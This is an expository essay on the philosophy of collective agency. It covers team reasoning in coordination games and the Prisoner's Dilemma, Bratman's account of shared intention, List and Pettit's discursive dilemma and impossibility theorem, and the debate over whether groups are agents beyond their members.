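Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. It has two equilibria in which the players' choices match, one on the left and one on the right. The left is clearly better, but best-reply reasoning doesn't single it out. The passer should kick left if the receiver will run left, and right if the receiver will run right, and the receiver is in the same position. Common knowledge that both are rational doesn't help, since each player can infer from it only that the other will choose a best reply to whatever they expect. If the passer thinks the receiver will run left with probability p, kicking left is better when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3, but the definition of rationality doesn't determine p.

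In practice, people find the Hi-Lo game easy. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, report an experiment in which 56 students played two versions of it. The better option paid ten times as much as the worse one in the first version and only a ninth more in the second, and 54 students chose it in each. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by imperfect rationality. One such explanation is that each student expected their partner to choose at random, which makes the better option the best reply, but this requires each student to think that their partner isn't reasoning about the game at all.

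### Choosing a combination

A team reasoner ranks the possible combinations of actions by how well they serve the group's aim, then does their own part in the best one. For the footballers, both choosing left scores 2, both choosing right scores 1, and either mismatch scores 0. The passer therefore kicks left, without having to predict what the receiver will do.

In Gold and Sugden's basic version, team reasoning works only if the players have common knowledge that each of them identifies with the group (thinks of it as a single unit pursuing a single aim), that each wants to achieve that aim, and that one combination of actions serves it best. If two combinations tie for best, the procedure gives no answer. When the group has only one member, the procedure reduces to ordinary individual choice.

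Caring about the group is not enough for team reasoning. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, explains this with Bacharach's distinction between a team reasoner and a "team benefactor", who wants the best for the team but still asks "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" Making the footballers more generous would change nothing, because they already want the same outcome.

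### Two people fishing the same waters

Team reasoning can also lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' interests conflict. In Gold and Sugden's example, two people share a resource such as a stock of fish. Each takes either a moderate or a large amount this season, and what they leave determines how much there will be next season. The numbers show what each gets over both seasons:

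| | Second takes a moderate amount | Second takes a large amount |
|---|---|---|
| First takes a moderate amount | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First takes a large amount | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each does better by taking a large amount whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other takes a small amount and 2 instead of 1 if the other takes a large one. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to take a large amount, and each gets 2 when they could each have had 3.

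If the group's aim is to maximise the total, a team reasoner concludes that both people should take a moderate amount, and so takes a moderate amount. The total is 6 if both do this, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. Any other aim that ranks 3, 3 above every other outcome would give the same result. An aim that favours what is better for both will rank 3, 3 above 2, 2, but to give this result it must also rank 3, 3 above 4, 1 and 1, 4. If the group's only aim were to enrich the first person, team reasoning would lead the first to take a large amount and the second to take a moderate amount.

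The economist Ken Binmore calls this kind of result "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs already include everything that matters to the players, someone who cooperates cannot have those payoffs. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, replies that the payoffs describe what each player wants when deciding as an individual. Team reasoning changes who is deciding, and what the pair wants need not match what either player wants alone. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means accepting that cooperating does not serve a player's individual aims. Hi-Lo is therefore better evidence that standard theory leaves something out, because the players' individual aims already agree in that game.

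### Whether the reasoning makes an intention collective

Gold and Sugden use the theory of team reasoning to criticise accounts of collective intention, including Bratman's. They imagine two people in conflict over something valuable. Each can play "dove", offering to share but backing down if challenged, or "hawk", demanding everything and being ready to fight. Two doves get 2 each, and two hawks lose 5 each. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove 0. Suppose everyone knows that the person in the first position almost always plays hawk and the other almost always plays dove. This is an equilibrium. Gold and Sugden argue that each player could intend this outcome and believe it will come about partly through the other's matching intention. That seems to satisfy the core of Bratman's account, although one player is simply giving in to the other.

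On their view, an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it, and accounts like this go wrong by looking for something special in the intention itself. Suppose two people both choose the better option in Hi-Lo. Although their behaviour is the same in either case, their intentions are individual if each chose it because they thought the other equally likely to choose either option, and collective if each chose it as their part of the best combination for the pair.

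Bratman agrees that an equilibrium is not enough for acting together, and he can reply that interlocking intentions require each party to aim at the success of the other's intention, which the dove does not do. The dove would get 2 instead of 0 if the hawk backed down and offered to share, so the dove has no reason to help the hawk carry out the demand. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that Bratman also requires responsiveness and some willingness to help, but they object that he describes responsiveness only informally and relies on our prior understanding of cooperation. This objection is weaker against his later lecture, where he derives the pressure to help from the ordinary norms of planning.

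This reply deals with the hawk and the dove, but the two theories disagree more clearly about the footballers. Suppose each goes left only because the other always has. Each now intends the pass to succeed through the other's intention, and would adjust if the other stumbled. Bratman can call this a shared intention, whereas Gold and Sugden must treat the players' intentions as individual. Bratman's verdict seems better, because these intentions would guide the rest of the move just as well as intentions formed by team reasoning. But his account doesn't explain how the players could settle on the left the first time. Petersson argues that people with Bratman's intentions would still be unable to solve Hi-Lo, because each still asks what to do *for* the group from an individual point of view. Gold and Sugden themselves suggest combining the theories, so that a shared intention commits people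 to a joint activity and team reasoning determines each person's part in it.

### When the other person may not be reasoning this way

Bacharach dropped the assumption that everyone knows who is reasoning as a team member. In his model, each player has the same independent probability p of thinking about the game in terms of "we". A player who does so knows p and looks for the best plan for team reasoners to follow, while the others will take a large amount of fish.

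In the fishing game above, if team reasoners take a moderate amount, the average total is

6p² + 5 × 2p(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)² = 4 + 2p.

This is always more than the 4 they would get if team reasoners also took a large amount. They should therefore cooperate even if p is very small, because a single cooperator still raises the total.

A threshold appears only if one person cooperating alone is worse for the group than nobody cooperating. Suppose two moderate fishers get 4 each and two greedy ones get 3 each, while a lone moderate fisher gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the totals are now 8, 6 and 5. If team reasoners cooperate, the average total is

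8p² + 5 × 2p(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)² = 6 − 2p + 4p².

This exceeds 6 only when 4p² > 2p, so team reasoners should cooperate only if p is more than 1/2. A plan in which just one of the two cooperates when reasoning as a team member never helps, because it averages 6 − p.

The threshold depends on when the players assess the plan. Bacharach's calculation includes cases in which the person calculating turns out not to be a team reasoner, but someone who is already reasoning this way could leave those cases out. For that person, if p is 0.4, cooperating gives an expected total of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, which is more than 6, although the same plan averages only 5.84 in Bacharach's calculation. The threshold at this later point is 1/3. Players who share an aim and agree on every probability can therefore disagree about what "we" should do.

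Bacharach's team reasoners can end up cooperating with someone who takes advantage of them. He saw this as a strength, because typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate in experiments with anonymous, one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. Sugden objects that team reasoning is supposed to be for mutual advantage and should not leave anyone worse off. In his version, people act on it only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will act on it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that each country ratifies separately but that binds none of them until enough have ratified it.

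### How people start asking what "we" should do

For Bacharach, whether people think in terms of "we" depends on framing, meaning the concepts they use to understand their situation. He suggests that two players are more likely to think this way when they notice that both could do better than in some equilibrium. But noticing that the other player could double-cross them can keep them from thinking as a team. On this view, people don't choose to start team reasoning. Sugden leaves more room for choice, because someone can see that a problem concerns the team, and even be confident in the others, but still decide not to reason as a member.

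The philosopher Raimo Tuomela goes further, holding that people can sometimes choose the group's point of view rationally. Petersson cites an argument by Elisabeth Pacherie against this. Suppose the two fishers must first decide whether to ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?" If each asks "Which question should I ask?", the answer is the first, because the second would lead them to cooperate against their own interest. If they ask "Which question should we ask?", the answer is the second, but they have already taken the group's point of view. The same problem arises again if they try to decide which of these higher-level questions to ask.

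The argument shows that people cannot reason their way from purely individual aims to team reasoning in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that team reasoning is irrational once they have started. Gold notes that ordinary decision theory has a similar difficulty, since it has to explain why people should act for their interests over a lifetime when these can conflict with their interests at one moment. The comparison helps, but it doesn't settle which group people should reason with, since they belong to many at once. Some philosophers turn to morality. Donald Regan, for example, held that people ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences overall. That would give people a reason to start team reasoning, but not one that depends only on their existing aims.

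### One agent, or several who think alike

The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* list possible uses of team reasoning, including to explain how several people could make up a single subject. Gold and Sugden call groups that reason this way group agents, but they use the term broadly enough to include two strangers pushing a car, and they make no claim about what such groups ultimately are.

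A footballer can ask "What should we do?" and kick left while the receiver is thinking only about himself. The passer has then reasoned as a member of a team, but there is no group agent because the receiver has not. Petersson's account allows for this. He thinks that an intention in one person's head can be held from the group's perspective, much as someone on the phone to a friend in another city can say "It's raining" and mean that it is raining there.

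If both players reason this way, the pair has something like an aim and acts to further it. That aim may differ from what each member privately wants. For example, two friends might both prefer wine bars to pubs but rank pubs higher when deciding as a pair, because they have always gone to pubs. Still, we can explain why both turn up at the pub by each friend's own thoughts about the pair. By List's test, a group is an agent only if we cannot explain its behaviour without treating it as one, so the friends are two agents who think alike.

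Team members may also disagree about what is best for the group. Blomberg imagines two people moving a heavy table, each reasoning about what would be best for the pair. One concludes that they should walk in single file, the other that they should walk side by side. Each reasons on behalf of a single imagined agent, but could still shove the other into position. With team reasoning, people can act on a ranking they already share, but it gives a group whose members disagree no way to arrive at one.

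## When a group has judgments of its own

Groups whose members disagree usually have a rule for making decisions, such as a majority vote or a chair with the final say. The members can then carry out the decision together. A group that applies such a rule to one question after another also builds up a record of judgments and aims, which its members may have to act on even if they disagree. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group organised in this way can be an agent.

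### What a group agent must be able to do

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit's 2011 book requires an agent to be able to process its beliefs and desires so as to act on them. This is the hard part for a group. Its beliefs must respond to evidence, or acting on them won't reliably get it what it wants. They must also be consistent with one another. A company that believes its market is both growing and shrinking can't use those beliefs to decide whether to build a factory.

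Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that an agent must manage this in varied circumstances. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it copes with only one simple kind of change, so Pettit doesn't count it as an agent. He applies the same test to people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to attempt a rescue alone, so they form a chain and save the child. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child was on a crumbling cliff edge, we could guess what such helpful people would do, but nothing about how the group is organised settles what it would do. A church or a club has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these would still operate if the membership changed. Variety is a matter of degree, however, and a few regular swimmers who agree on a rescue drill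 would fall between the people on the beach and the club.

The rescuers share an intention without being a group agent. The members of a group agent, meanwhile, need not share an intention, because Pettit requires much less of them than Bratman requires of people who share one. Members must play their parts, accept that others will play theirs, and foresee that this contributes to what the group does. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation can meet these conditions without caring whether the company succeeds. Ant colonies and beehives pursue goals without even this much consent, and Pettit accepts that they are group agents of a kind. But he assumes that human beings do not form group agents through automatic responses alone, since we regard what we do for a group as our own action, for which others can hold us responsible.

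The members also need a statement of the group's aims and beliefs to go along with. Pettit starts from Thomas Hobbes's suggestion that a group can appoint one person to speak for it. This spokesperson announces the group's aims and beliefs, and the members act accordingly. The group acquires these attitudes because its members go along with the announcement, so the spokesperson is not reporting attitudes it already had. Hobbes also thought that a majority vote could do the spokesperson's job, which seems the natural arrangement for a group of equals.

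### Three colleagues and a train

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three colleagues on their way to a conference in Chicago have to decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree that they should take it if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, and otherwise not. They judge as follows:

| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
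|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote only on whether to take the train, they unanimously decide against it. If they vote on the three conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, they decide to take it, because each condition passes by two votes to one. If they vote on all four questions, the group judges that the train meets every condition for taking it, but also that they should not take it.

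The problem arises because a different pair supports each condition, not because any of the three has reasoned badly. A and C think the train is safe enough, B and C think it is quick enough, and A and B think it is scenic enough, but nobody thinks it is all three.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one thinks the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002) point out in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the same thing can happen to any group whose decisions bear on one another, even if it makes them months apart. They imagine a political party that votes on cutting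 taxes in January, on spending more on defence in June, and on cutting other spending in September. If different majorities pass the first two motions and defeat the third, the party's budget may not add up. They call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

The dilemma need not be rare. Suppose each of three judges is equally likely to accept both findings, only the first, only the second or neither, independently of the others. Of the 64 possible combinations of their views, 6 produce the dilemma, or about 9 per cent. In a very large court of this kind, the figure would approach 25 per cent, because both findings would win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about one judge in four would accept both. Judges who tend to agree with one another would face the dilemma less often.

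### Why similar rules also fail

One might hope to avoid the dilemma by requiring a two-thirds majority, or by some other change to the voting rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule of the same general type will work. They consider groups that have to judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. They assume that each member's own judgments are rational, and they want a rule that turns these into judgments of the group. The rule should meet six conditions:

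| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rational members' judgments |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition |
| Completeness | For each proposition under consideration, the group accepts either it or its negation |
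| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it accepts |

The theorem is that no rule meets all six. The proof for three members needs only one combination of views:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
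| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. Anonymity means only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. So the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has not accepted "not both". But deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has not done.

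Majority voting fails in the first way. At least when there are no ties, it meets the first three conditions, but it makes the group accept P and Q separately while denying that both are true. A unanimity rule fails in the second way, because it leaves the group without a view on any of the questions. The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members if we add members in pairs, one accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. If the number is even, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

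Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A person thinking alone lets some judgments depend on others rather than treating every proposition in the same way, and groups can do this too. In their later paper *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on a proposition generally has to depend on its members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments on that proposition.

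The theorem also covers only yes-or-no judgments. Suppose each colleague is certain of every answer in the train table and they average their probabilities. The group then gives each condition a probability of 2/3 and all three together a probability of 0. These probabilities are consistent because they fit a case in which exactly one condition fails and each is equally likely to be the one. If the colleagues act on the averages, they stay off the train and face no dilemma. But if they have to state their reasons as yes-or-no judgments, as a court does, and they accept whatever is more likely than not, they get the same inconsistent judgments as in the bottom row of the table.

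### Ways out and what they cost

The colleagues could vote only on the three conditions and let the results decide whether they take the train. This gives up systematicity, because the group no longer treats the conclusion like the other questions. The procedure suits groups that have to justify their decisions, such as promotions committees. But here it makes all three colleagues take a train that each of them thinks they should not take. Any of them could prevent this by voting dishonestly. If A says that the train is not scenic enough, that condition fails by two votes to one.

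The members also have to agree on which questions count as premises. A colleague who is sure they shouldn't take the train might infer that the train must fail one of the conditions, using the others' conclusion as a premise. The chosen premises must be logically independent, since otherwise the dilemma can come up among the premises themselves.

A group can instead give priority to its earlier decisions. If they already imply an answer to a new question, the group adopts that answer without counting votes. The result then depends on the order of the questions, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. If the colleagues start with the three conditions, they take the train. If they vote on safety, then on speed and then on whether to take the train, they reject the train and are committed to the view that it isn't scenic enough, though two of them think it is.

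Pettit describes a more flexible version, the straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against the group's earlier judgments. If there is a conflict, they discuss whether to drop the new judgment or an old one. The group's judgments therefore need not depend on the order of the questions, but the members may not agree on what to drop. Pettit accepts that if nobody gives way, the group may have to dissolve.

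Giving up anonymity allows one member to decide everything. That member's judgments are consistent, so the group's are too, but the other members' views no longer count. This arrangement also makes the group a doubtful example of group agency because, as Pettit observes, we could describe it as one individual with many helpers. Companies often use a milder arrangement, in which directors have authority to keep the company's positions consistent and shareholders can revolt if the directors misuse it.

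A group can also give up completeness and accept only what all its members accept. The three colleagues would then agree not to take the train and have no collective view about why. That is enough for getting into town, but List and Pettit think that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done. A lower threshold can also guarantee consistency. For k questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k is enough, so four questions require more than three quarters. Each of the group's judgments is then rejected by fewer than a quarter of the members, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. But the threshold rises with the number of questions, and fifty connected questions would require majorities of more than 98 per cent.

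Majority voting itself gives consistent judgments if the members' views are similar enough in structure. Suppose we can line up an odd number of people so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three colleagues cannot form such a line, because each is the only one to reject some condition and so would have to stand at one of the two ends. Discussion may bring people closer to this pattern, but a group can't count on it.

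List and Pettit reject tolerating inconsistent judgments because such judgments could hardly guide action. But individual people are agents despite having inconsistent beliefs, so occasional inconsistency cannot disqualify a group. Pettit's later paper gives a better reason for ruling out simple majority voting. A group bound by majority votes could not respond when someone pointed out a contradiction, as a person can by thinking again.

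### A view that no member holds

Pettit concludes that a group agent must have a mind of its own, in the sense that its views cannot just mirror its members' views question by question. When the dilemma arises, a group must reject something that most of its members accept in order to be consistent. Whether this makes the group anything beyond its members is a separate question.

A consistent group must sometimes overrule a majority of its members, but it will overrule all of them only under certain procedures, such as voting on the premises. If the colleagues in the train example vote on the conditions, the group concludes that they should take the train, although none of them thinks so. They could also be consistent by deciding that the train is not safe enough and staying off it, which is exactly what B thinks. A group can always achieve consistency by adopting some member's whole set of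 judgments, and it need not choose the same member every time.

Some groups have good reason to use such procedures. If a committee has announced its criteria for promotion and found that a candidate meets each of them, it can hardly refuse the promotion because its members privately reached a different conclusion. Pettit adds that a group is less able than a person to disown its announcements. A person who fails to act on a stated belief can claim to have been wrong about what they believed, but a group cannot if its authorised statements determine what it believes.

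*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of whether real groups behave like this, based on the influence of court rulings as precedents. Sometimes a majority of the judges supports a court's rationale but only a minority supports a premise stated for it. If such premises had as much force in later cases as the rationales, that would be evidence that the court has a mind of its own. The study found no such gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This counts against treating the dilemma as proof that groups in general have minds of their own. It is weaker evidence about groups such as a company board that publishes its decisions but not its members' votes, because outsiders then know only the board's stated position.

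### Whether rational planners make a rational group

Ann and Bill have no voting rule, and Bratman does not think they need one to plan rationally together. In his 2014 book, he argues that if people want to cooperate and each follows the norms of individual planning, it should be possible to combine their intentions into one social plan that is consistent and stable and specifies the necessary means in time. When a group falls short of this, it is normally because some member has violated one of those norms.

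Szigeti objects that this fits badly with game theory and with social choice theory, which studies rules for combining people's preferences or judgments. Game theory describes situations in which individually rational choices lead to a result that is worse for everyone, as with the two people who overfish the same waters. Social choice theory shows that combining rational attitudes can produce irrational ones. Szigeti's example is Condorcet's paradox. Suppose Ann prefers Boston to Chicago and Chicago to Denver, Bill prefers Chicago to Denver and Denver to Boston, and Carol prefers Denver to Boston and Boston to Chicago. Two of the three prefer Boston to Chicago, two prefer Chicago to Denver, and two prefer Denver to Boston, so whichever city they pick, a majority would prefer another.

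The game-theoretic part of the objection is weak because the two fishers don't share an intention. If each intended that they preserve the stock, partly through the other's intention to do so, taking a large catch would conflict with that fisher's own plan, and Bratman could explain what was wrong with it.

The part about combining attitudes is stronger. Suppose the three friends have settled on a city and vote separately on whether to fly, whether to stay in a good hotel and whether to keep to a budget that can't cover both. Ann votes for the flight and the hotel but against the budget. Bill votes for the flight and the budget, and Carol votes for the hotel and the budget. Each friend has voted for something feasible, but all three proposals pass by two votes to one, leaving the group with a plan it can't carry out.

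Bratman has a good reply. Each friend intends that they make the trip through sub-plans that mesh, so once they notice the problem, each is under rational pressure to help solve it. But the norms of individual planning require only that something change, without specifying what. Each can reasonably hold out for a while, hoping another will give way, and the booking deadline may pass in the meantime. To avoid this, they need something beyond those norms, such as a willingness to take turns or toss a coin. Szigeti concludes only that shared agency can be quite difficult to achieve, not that it is impossible. Since Bratman's claim is only about what is normally the case, this qualifies it without refuting it.

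Szigeti sees two ways to respond to the gap between individual and collective rationality. The first holds that groups are literally agents, subject to norms of rationality, and that members must sometimes let the group's reasons guide them. The second denies that collective irrationality is the failure of any collective agent, so either some individual is to blame for it or nobody is. The second response fits the three friends better. They share an intention, but like the rescuers on the beach they have no standing procedure for making decisions, so there is no group agent that could have failed. The first is more plausible for a company whose directors are supposed to catch such conflicts. If its board approves a dividend, a new factory and a limit on borrowing that rules out paying for both, the company's plan is flawed even if every director voted for a combination it could afford.

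## Whether a group agent is anything beyond its members

If a company's plan can be flawed even when every director voted for a combination the company could afford, the plan seems to belong to the company itself. Realists about group agents take this literally and think we have to count some groups as agents in addition to their members. They don't believe in a group soul, and List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the group's organisation together determine everything about the group. Eliminativists think talk of what a group believes or wants is at best a convenient shorthand.

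The realist argument has three premises:

1. A group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes on the same questions.
2. Explaining what the group does requires ascribing attitudes to the group.
3. If our best explanations can't do without something, it is real.

If all three are true, some groups really have attitudes of their own.

The discursive dilemma supports premise 1, because two groups whose members hold exactly the same views can reach opposite decisions if they use different procedures.

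Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Premise 3 is familiar from arguments for the entities of physics, but Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, points out that such arguments need a theory clearly better than its rivals. In social science, individualists offer rival explanations of the same events, based on how people respond to their situations. Anyone who can't believe in group minds can therefore reject premise 2 instead of accepting the conclusion. List and Pettit appeal to how well we can predict groups by treating them as agents, but a useful way of making predictions need not describe anything real.

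### Members who keep the group consistent

We don't credit a puppet with a mind, however cleverly it behaves, because the puppeteer's mind explains its behaviour. Roth asks whether the members explain a group's consistency in the same way. Suppose the three colleagues at the airport vote on the conditions and then board the train, though each thinks they shouldn't. If each of them intends to keep the group consistent and to go along with the result, their own intentions can explain why they board. The group's judgment seemed necessary to explain it only because the table of votes left those intentions out.

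In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit argues that groups with a purpose are bound to make their judgments consistent. A political party, for example, would become a laughing stock if it contradicted itself. Roth asks who sees this need for consistency. If the party does, the argument assumes the group agent it is meant to establish. If the members do, they have good reason to keep the party consistent, and their own reasoning explains why it is consistent.

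Roth concedes that premise 2 could still be true if the members were irrational. They might board the train out of peer pressure, without any intention that made sense of it. A theory that explained the group's conduct by the group's attitudes would not need the members to be rational, just as a theory of someone's beliefs need not mention what their brain is made of. But realists would then need the well-supported theory that premise 3 requires.

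The realist can also answer that the members' intentions refer to the group's judgments. Someone who intends to do whatever the group decides can't act on that intention until there is a decision, so the explanation has to include the decision. For three colleagues making one choice, Roth can reply that the "decision" is just the result of a count. This reply is less convincing for a church that keeps the same commitments through several generations. The commitments explain a pattern that continues when the members change, whereas an explanation based on particular people's intentions has to start again with each generation.

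### Voting to get a result

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that treating a group as an agent hides how its members manipulate it. In his example, a committee decides whether to give an academic tenure, which is a permanent post. It will do so if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. The three members believe the following:

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Give tenure? |
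|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the committee votes on the two qualities and derives its decision from the results. If everyone votes honestly, the candidate passes on both by two votes to one and gets tenure. But B cares only about the decision and knows how the others will vote, so B says that the candidate is not a good researcher:

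| | Vote on research | Vote on teaching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | |
| B | No (believes yes) | No | |
| C | No | Yes | |
| Committee | No | Yes | No tenure |

The committee now refuses tenure, as it would have if it had voted on tenure directly. Its judgments are consistent, but only because B lied. An outsider who treats the committee as one agent will conclude that it refused tenure because it thought the research was weak, although two of its three members think the research is good.

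Moen argues that this undermines the realist's appeal to procedures, because the members' preferences determine the outcome whichever procedure the committee uses. If B and C care most about the decision, the committee refuses tenure. If they care most about its findings on research and teaching, he argues, it grants tenure.

The claim about findings is doubtful. B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the opposite. Suppose the committee votes on tenure directly, refuses it, and then reverses its favourable finding on teaching to stay consistent. It then agrees with B about everything, so B has no reason to lie, but C does because the committee now disagrees with C about both qualities. If the committee's rule is instead to reverse both findings, it agrees with each of them about one quality, as it would if it had granted tenure, so neither clearly gains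 by lying. The procedure can therefore still affect the outcome.

Strategic voting can also give a group beliefs that all its members think are false. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support cutting emissions if it accepts this claim and also accepts that cuts would not harm the economy or restrict liberty too much. Two members oppose cuts, so they vote against all three claims, and the party denies something that all its members believe. When a person is wrong about something obvious, we normally look for a misleading feature of their surroundings. Here there was none, and Moen concludes that we can explain the error only by looking at the members.

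Franz Dietrich and List proved that, under conditions similar to those of List and Pettit's theorem, only a dictatorship prevents anyone from changing the outcome by misreporting their views. List and Pettit therefore suggest encouraging an ethos in which members approve of honest voting. Moen replies that this requires members to know one another's real views, and to disapprove of a lie even when most of them like its result.

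Realists have a better answer, which doesn't require members to vote honestly. Strategic voting explains how the party came to deny global warming, but it doesn't show that the party has no position. If its spokespeople repeat the denial and its legislators act on it, anyone who predicts the party's conduct from its members' private beliefs will get it wrong. Individuals also believe what suits them, and a smoker who refuses to accept that smoking is dangerous is still an agent. However, someone who knows the members' preferences as well as their beliefs may predict the party's conduct well. The realist's answer therefore works best when the party's position continues to guide people who didn't take part in the vote. If members vote tactically on every question and ignore the group's earlier decisions, its stated views will be little help in predicting what it does.

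### What "irreducible" means

Realists often say that a group's attitudes can't be reduced to those of its members. List and Pettit's theorem shows only that a rational group's judgment on a question can't always depend solely on its members' judgments on that question. The theorem leaves open whether other facts about the members could explain the group's judgment.

An episode in the history of accounting rules illustrates the difference. In 1995, the committee that wrote international accounting standards had three years to produce a core set, or stock market regulators would not endorse any of its work. To save time, its board copied most of an American standard on financial instruments and spent very little time on the technical details. The board's position on those details did not depend on what its members thought of each one, but their wish to meet the deadline easily explains it.

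List and Pettit can reply that the independence they claim for groups concerns what we can know, not what groups are made of. On their view, we have little chance of predicting a group agent, or of arguing with it, if we think only about individuals. This is reasonable for large companies but less so for a committee of three, whose members we can follow one by one. Being hard to predict from its parts is also not enough to make something an agent, since nobody can predict the weather by following each molecule of air, and the weather is not an agent. A company differs from the weather because its conduct fits a set of aims and responds to evidence, so the realist has to show in each case that this pattern exists.

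### One event with many agents

Ludwig thinks we can describe everything that institutions do without mentioning any agents except people. He reads "We sang the anthem" as meaning that several people were agents of one event, and he extends this reading to sentences about courts, companies and states. Bratman's review of Ludwig's 2017 book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, gives the example of the US Supreme Court's ruling in 1896 that segregation was constitutional. On Ludwig's analysis, to say that the Court ruled this way is to say that all its members in 1896, and nobody else, were agents of one event, and that this event was that ruling. People count as members because they satisfy and accept membership rules that enough people in the wider society accept.

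Ludwig's analysis explains how we can talk about the Court without supposing that it has a mind. Bratman's objections concern who the analysis counts as an agent. When a company makes an announcement through a spokesperson who is not a member, the analysis counts the members, but not the spokesperson, as agents of the announcement. Ludwig also suggests that a corporation's members are its shareholders, so talk of what a corporation does is not directly about managers who own no shares.

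Judges who do their job only for the pay pose a further problem. Ludwig holds that accepting a role in an institution involves an intention in favour of how the institution works. On this view, judges without that intention are not members of the state, so what they do in court is not directly part of what the state does. Ludwig doubts that such officials exist, because people who work in government have accepted their roles. But someone can know what a role requires and do it, and in that sense accept it, without caring whether the institution works. Bratman suggests counting these judges as members if their reasons for doing the job come from arrangements, such as salaries, that more committed people have set up.

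Even if an analysis of this kind succeeded, institutions could still be agents. Many philosophers explain a person's intentional action as a process involving that person's beliefs and intentions, without concluding that people never act. Bratman argues that we could likewise treat Ludwig's account as describing what happens when an institution acts. Ludwig rejects institutional agents mainly because he thinks an agent needs a rich web of connected attitudes, whereas the mind of a committee "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". List and Pettit agree that agents need such a web but think that some groups have one. Bratman questions whether every agent needs one.

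### Bratman's middle position

Bratman sees no need for a group mind when two people share an intention, but his 2022 book goes further for institutions. Roth (2023), reviewing the book in *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains that Bratman does not treat an institution as one large shared intention. Small groups within it may share intentions, but most members are not acting together with all the others.

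Social rules hold the institution together, including rules of procedure for settling conflicts between its parts. Bratman takes the idea of a social rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For a social rule to exist, people must generally behave in a certain way, and at least some of them must treat that behaviour as a standard to follow. Bratman explains the second condition by a shared policy among a core of participants. Others may comply for convenience or to keep their jobs.

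Bratman says that an institution intends an action if its procedures favour the action and this result then guides what people in the institution do. The result works much as an intention does in one person's planning, because it leads people to find the necessary means and rule out conflicting projects. For example, a medical supply company may intend to send supplies to a country although some of its managers want to reduce suffering and others want to keep promises to donors. The company itself need not have a view about why it is sending them. In *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, Hindriks (2023) replies that even if an institution can act for no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so.

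Roth doubts that this is enough for intention. Something that plays the role of an intention in a person's mind may count as one only because of the other attitudes around it. Bratman answers that the institution has a background of attitudes too, spread among its members. But these attitudes need not combine into one reason for the action, whereas a person's attitudes usually make sense of what that person intends. Roth also wonders why Bratman still needs shared intentions if so many people follow an institution's rules for strategic reasons, since one could try to explain everyone's compliance that way. Bratman's best reply is that people who comply strategically need something to respond to. An employee can comply to keep a job only if other people enforce the rules, and an account in which everyone merely anticipates everyone else leaves out the people who treat the rules as a standard.

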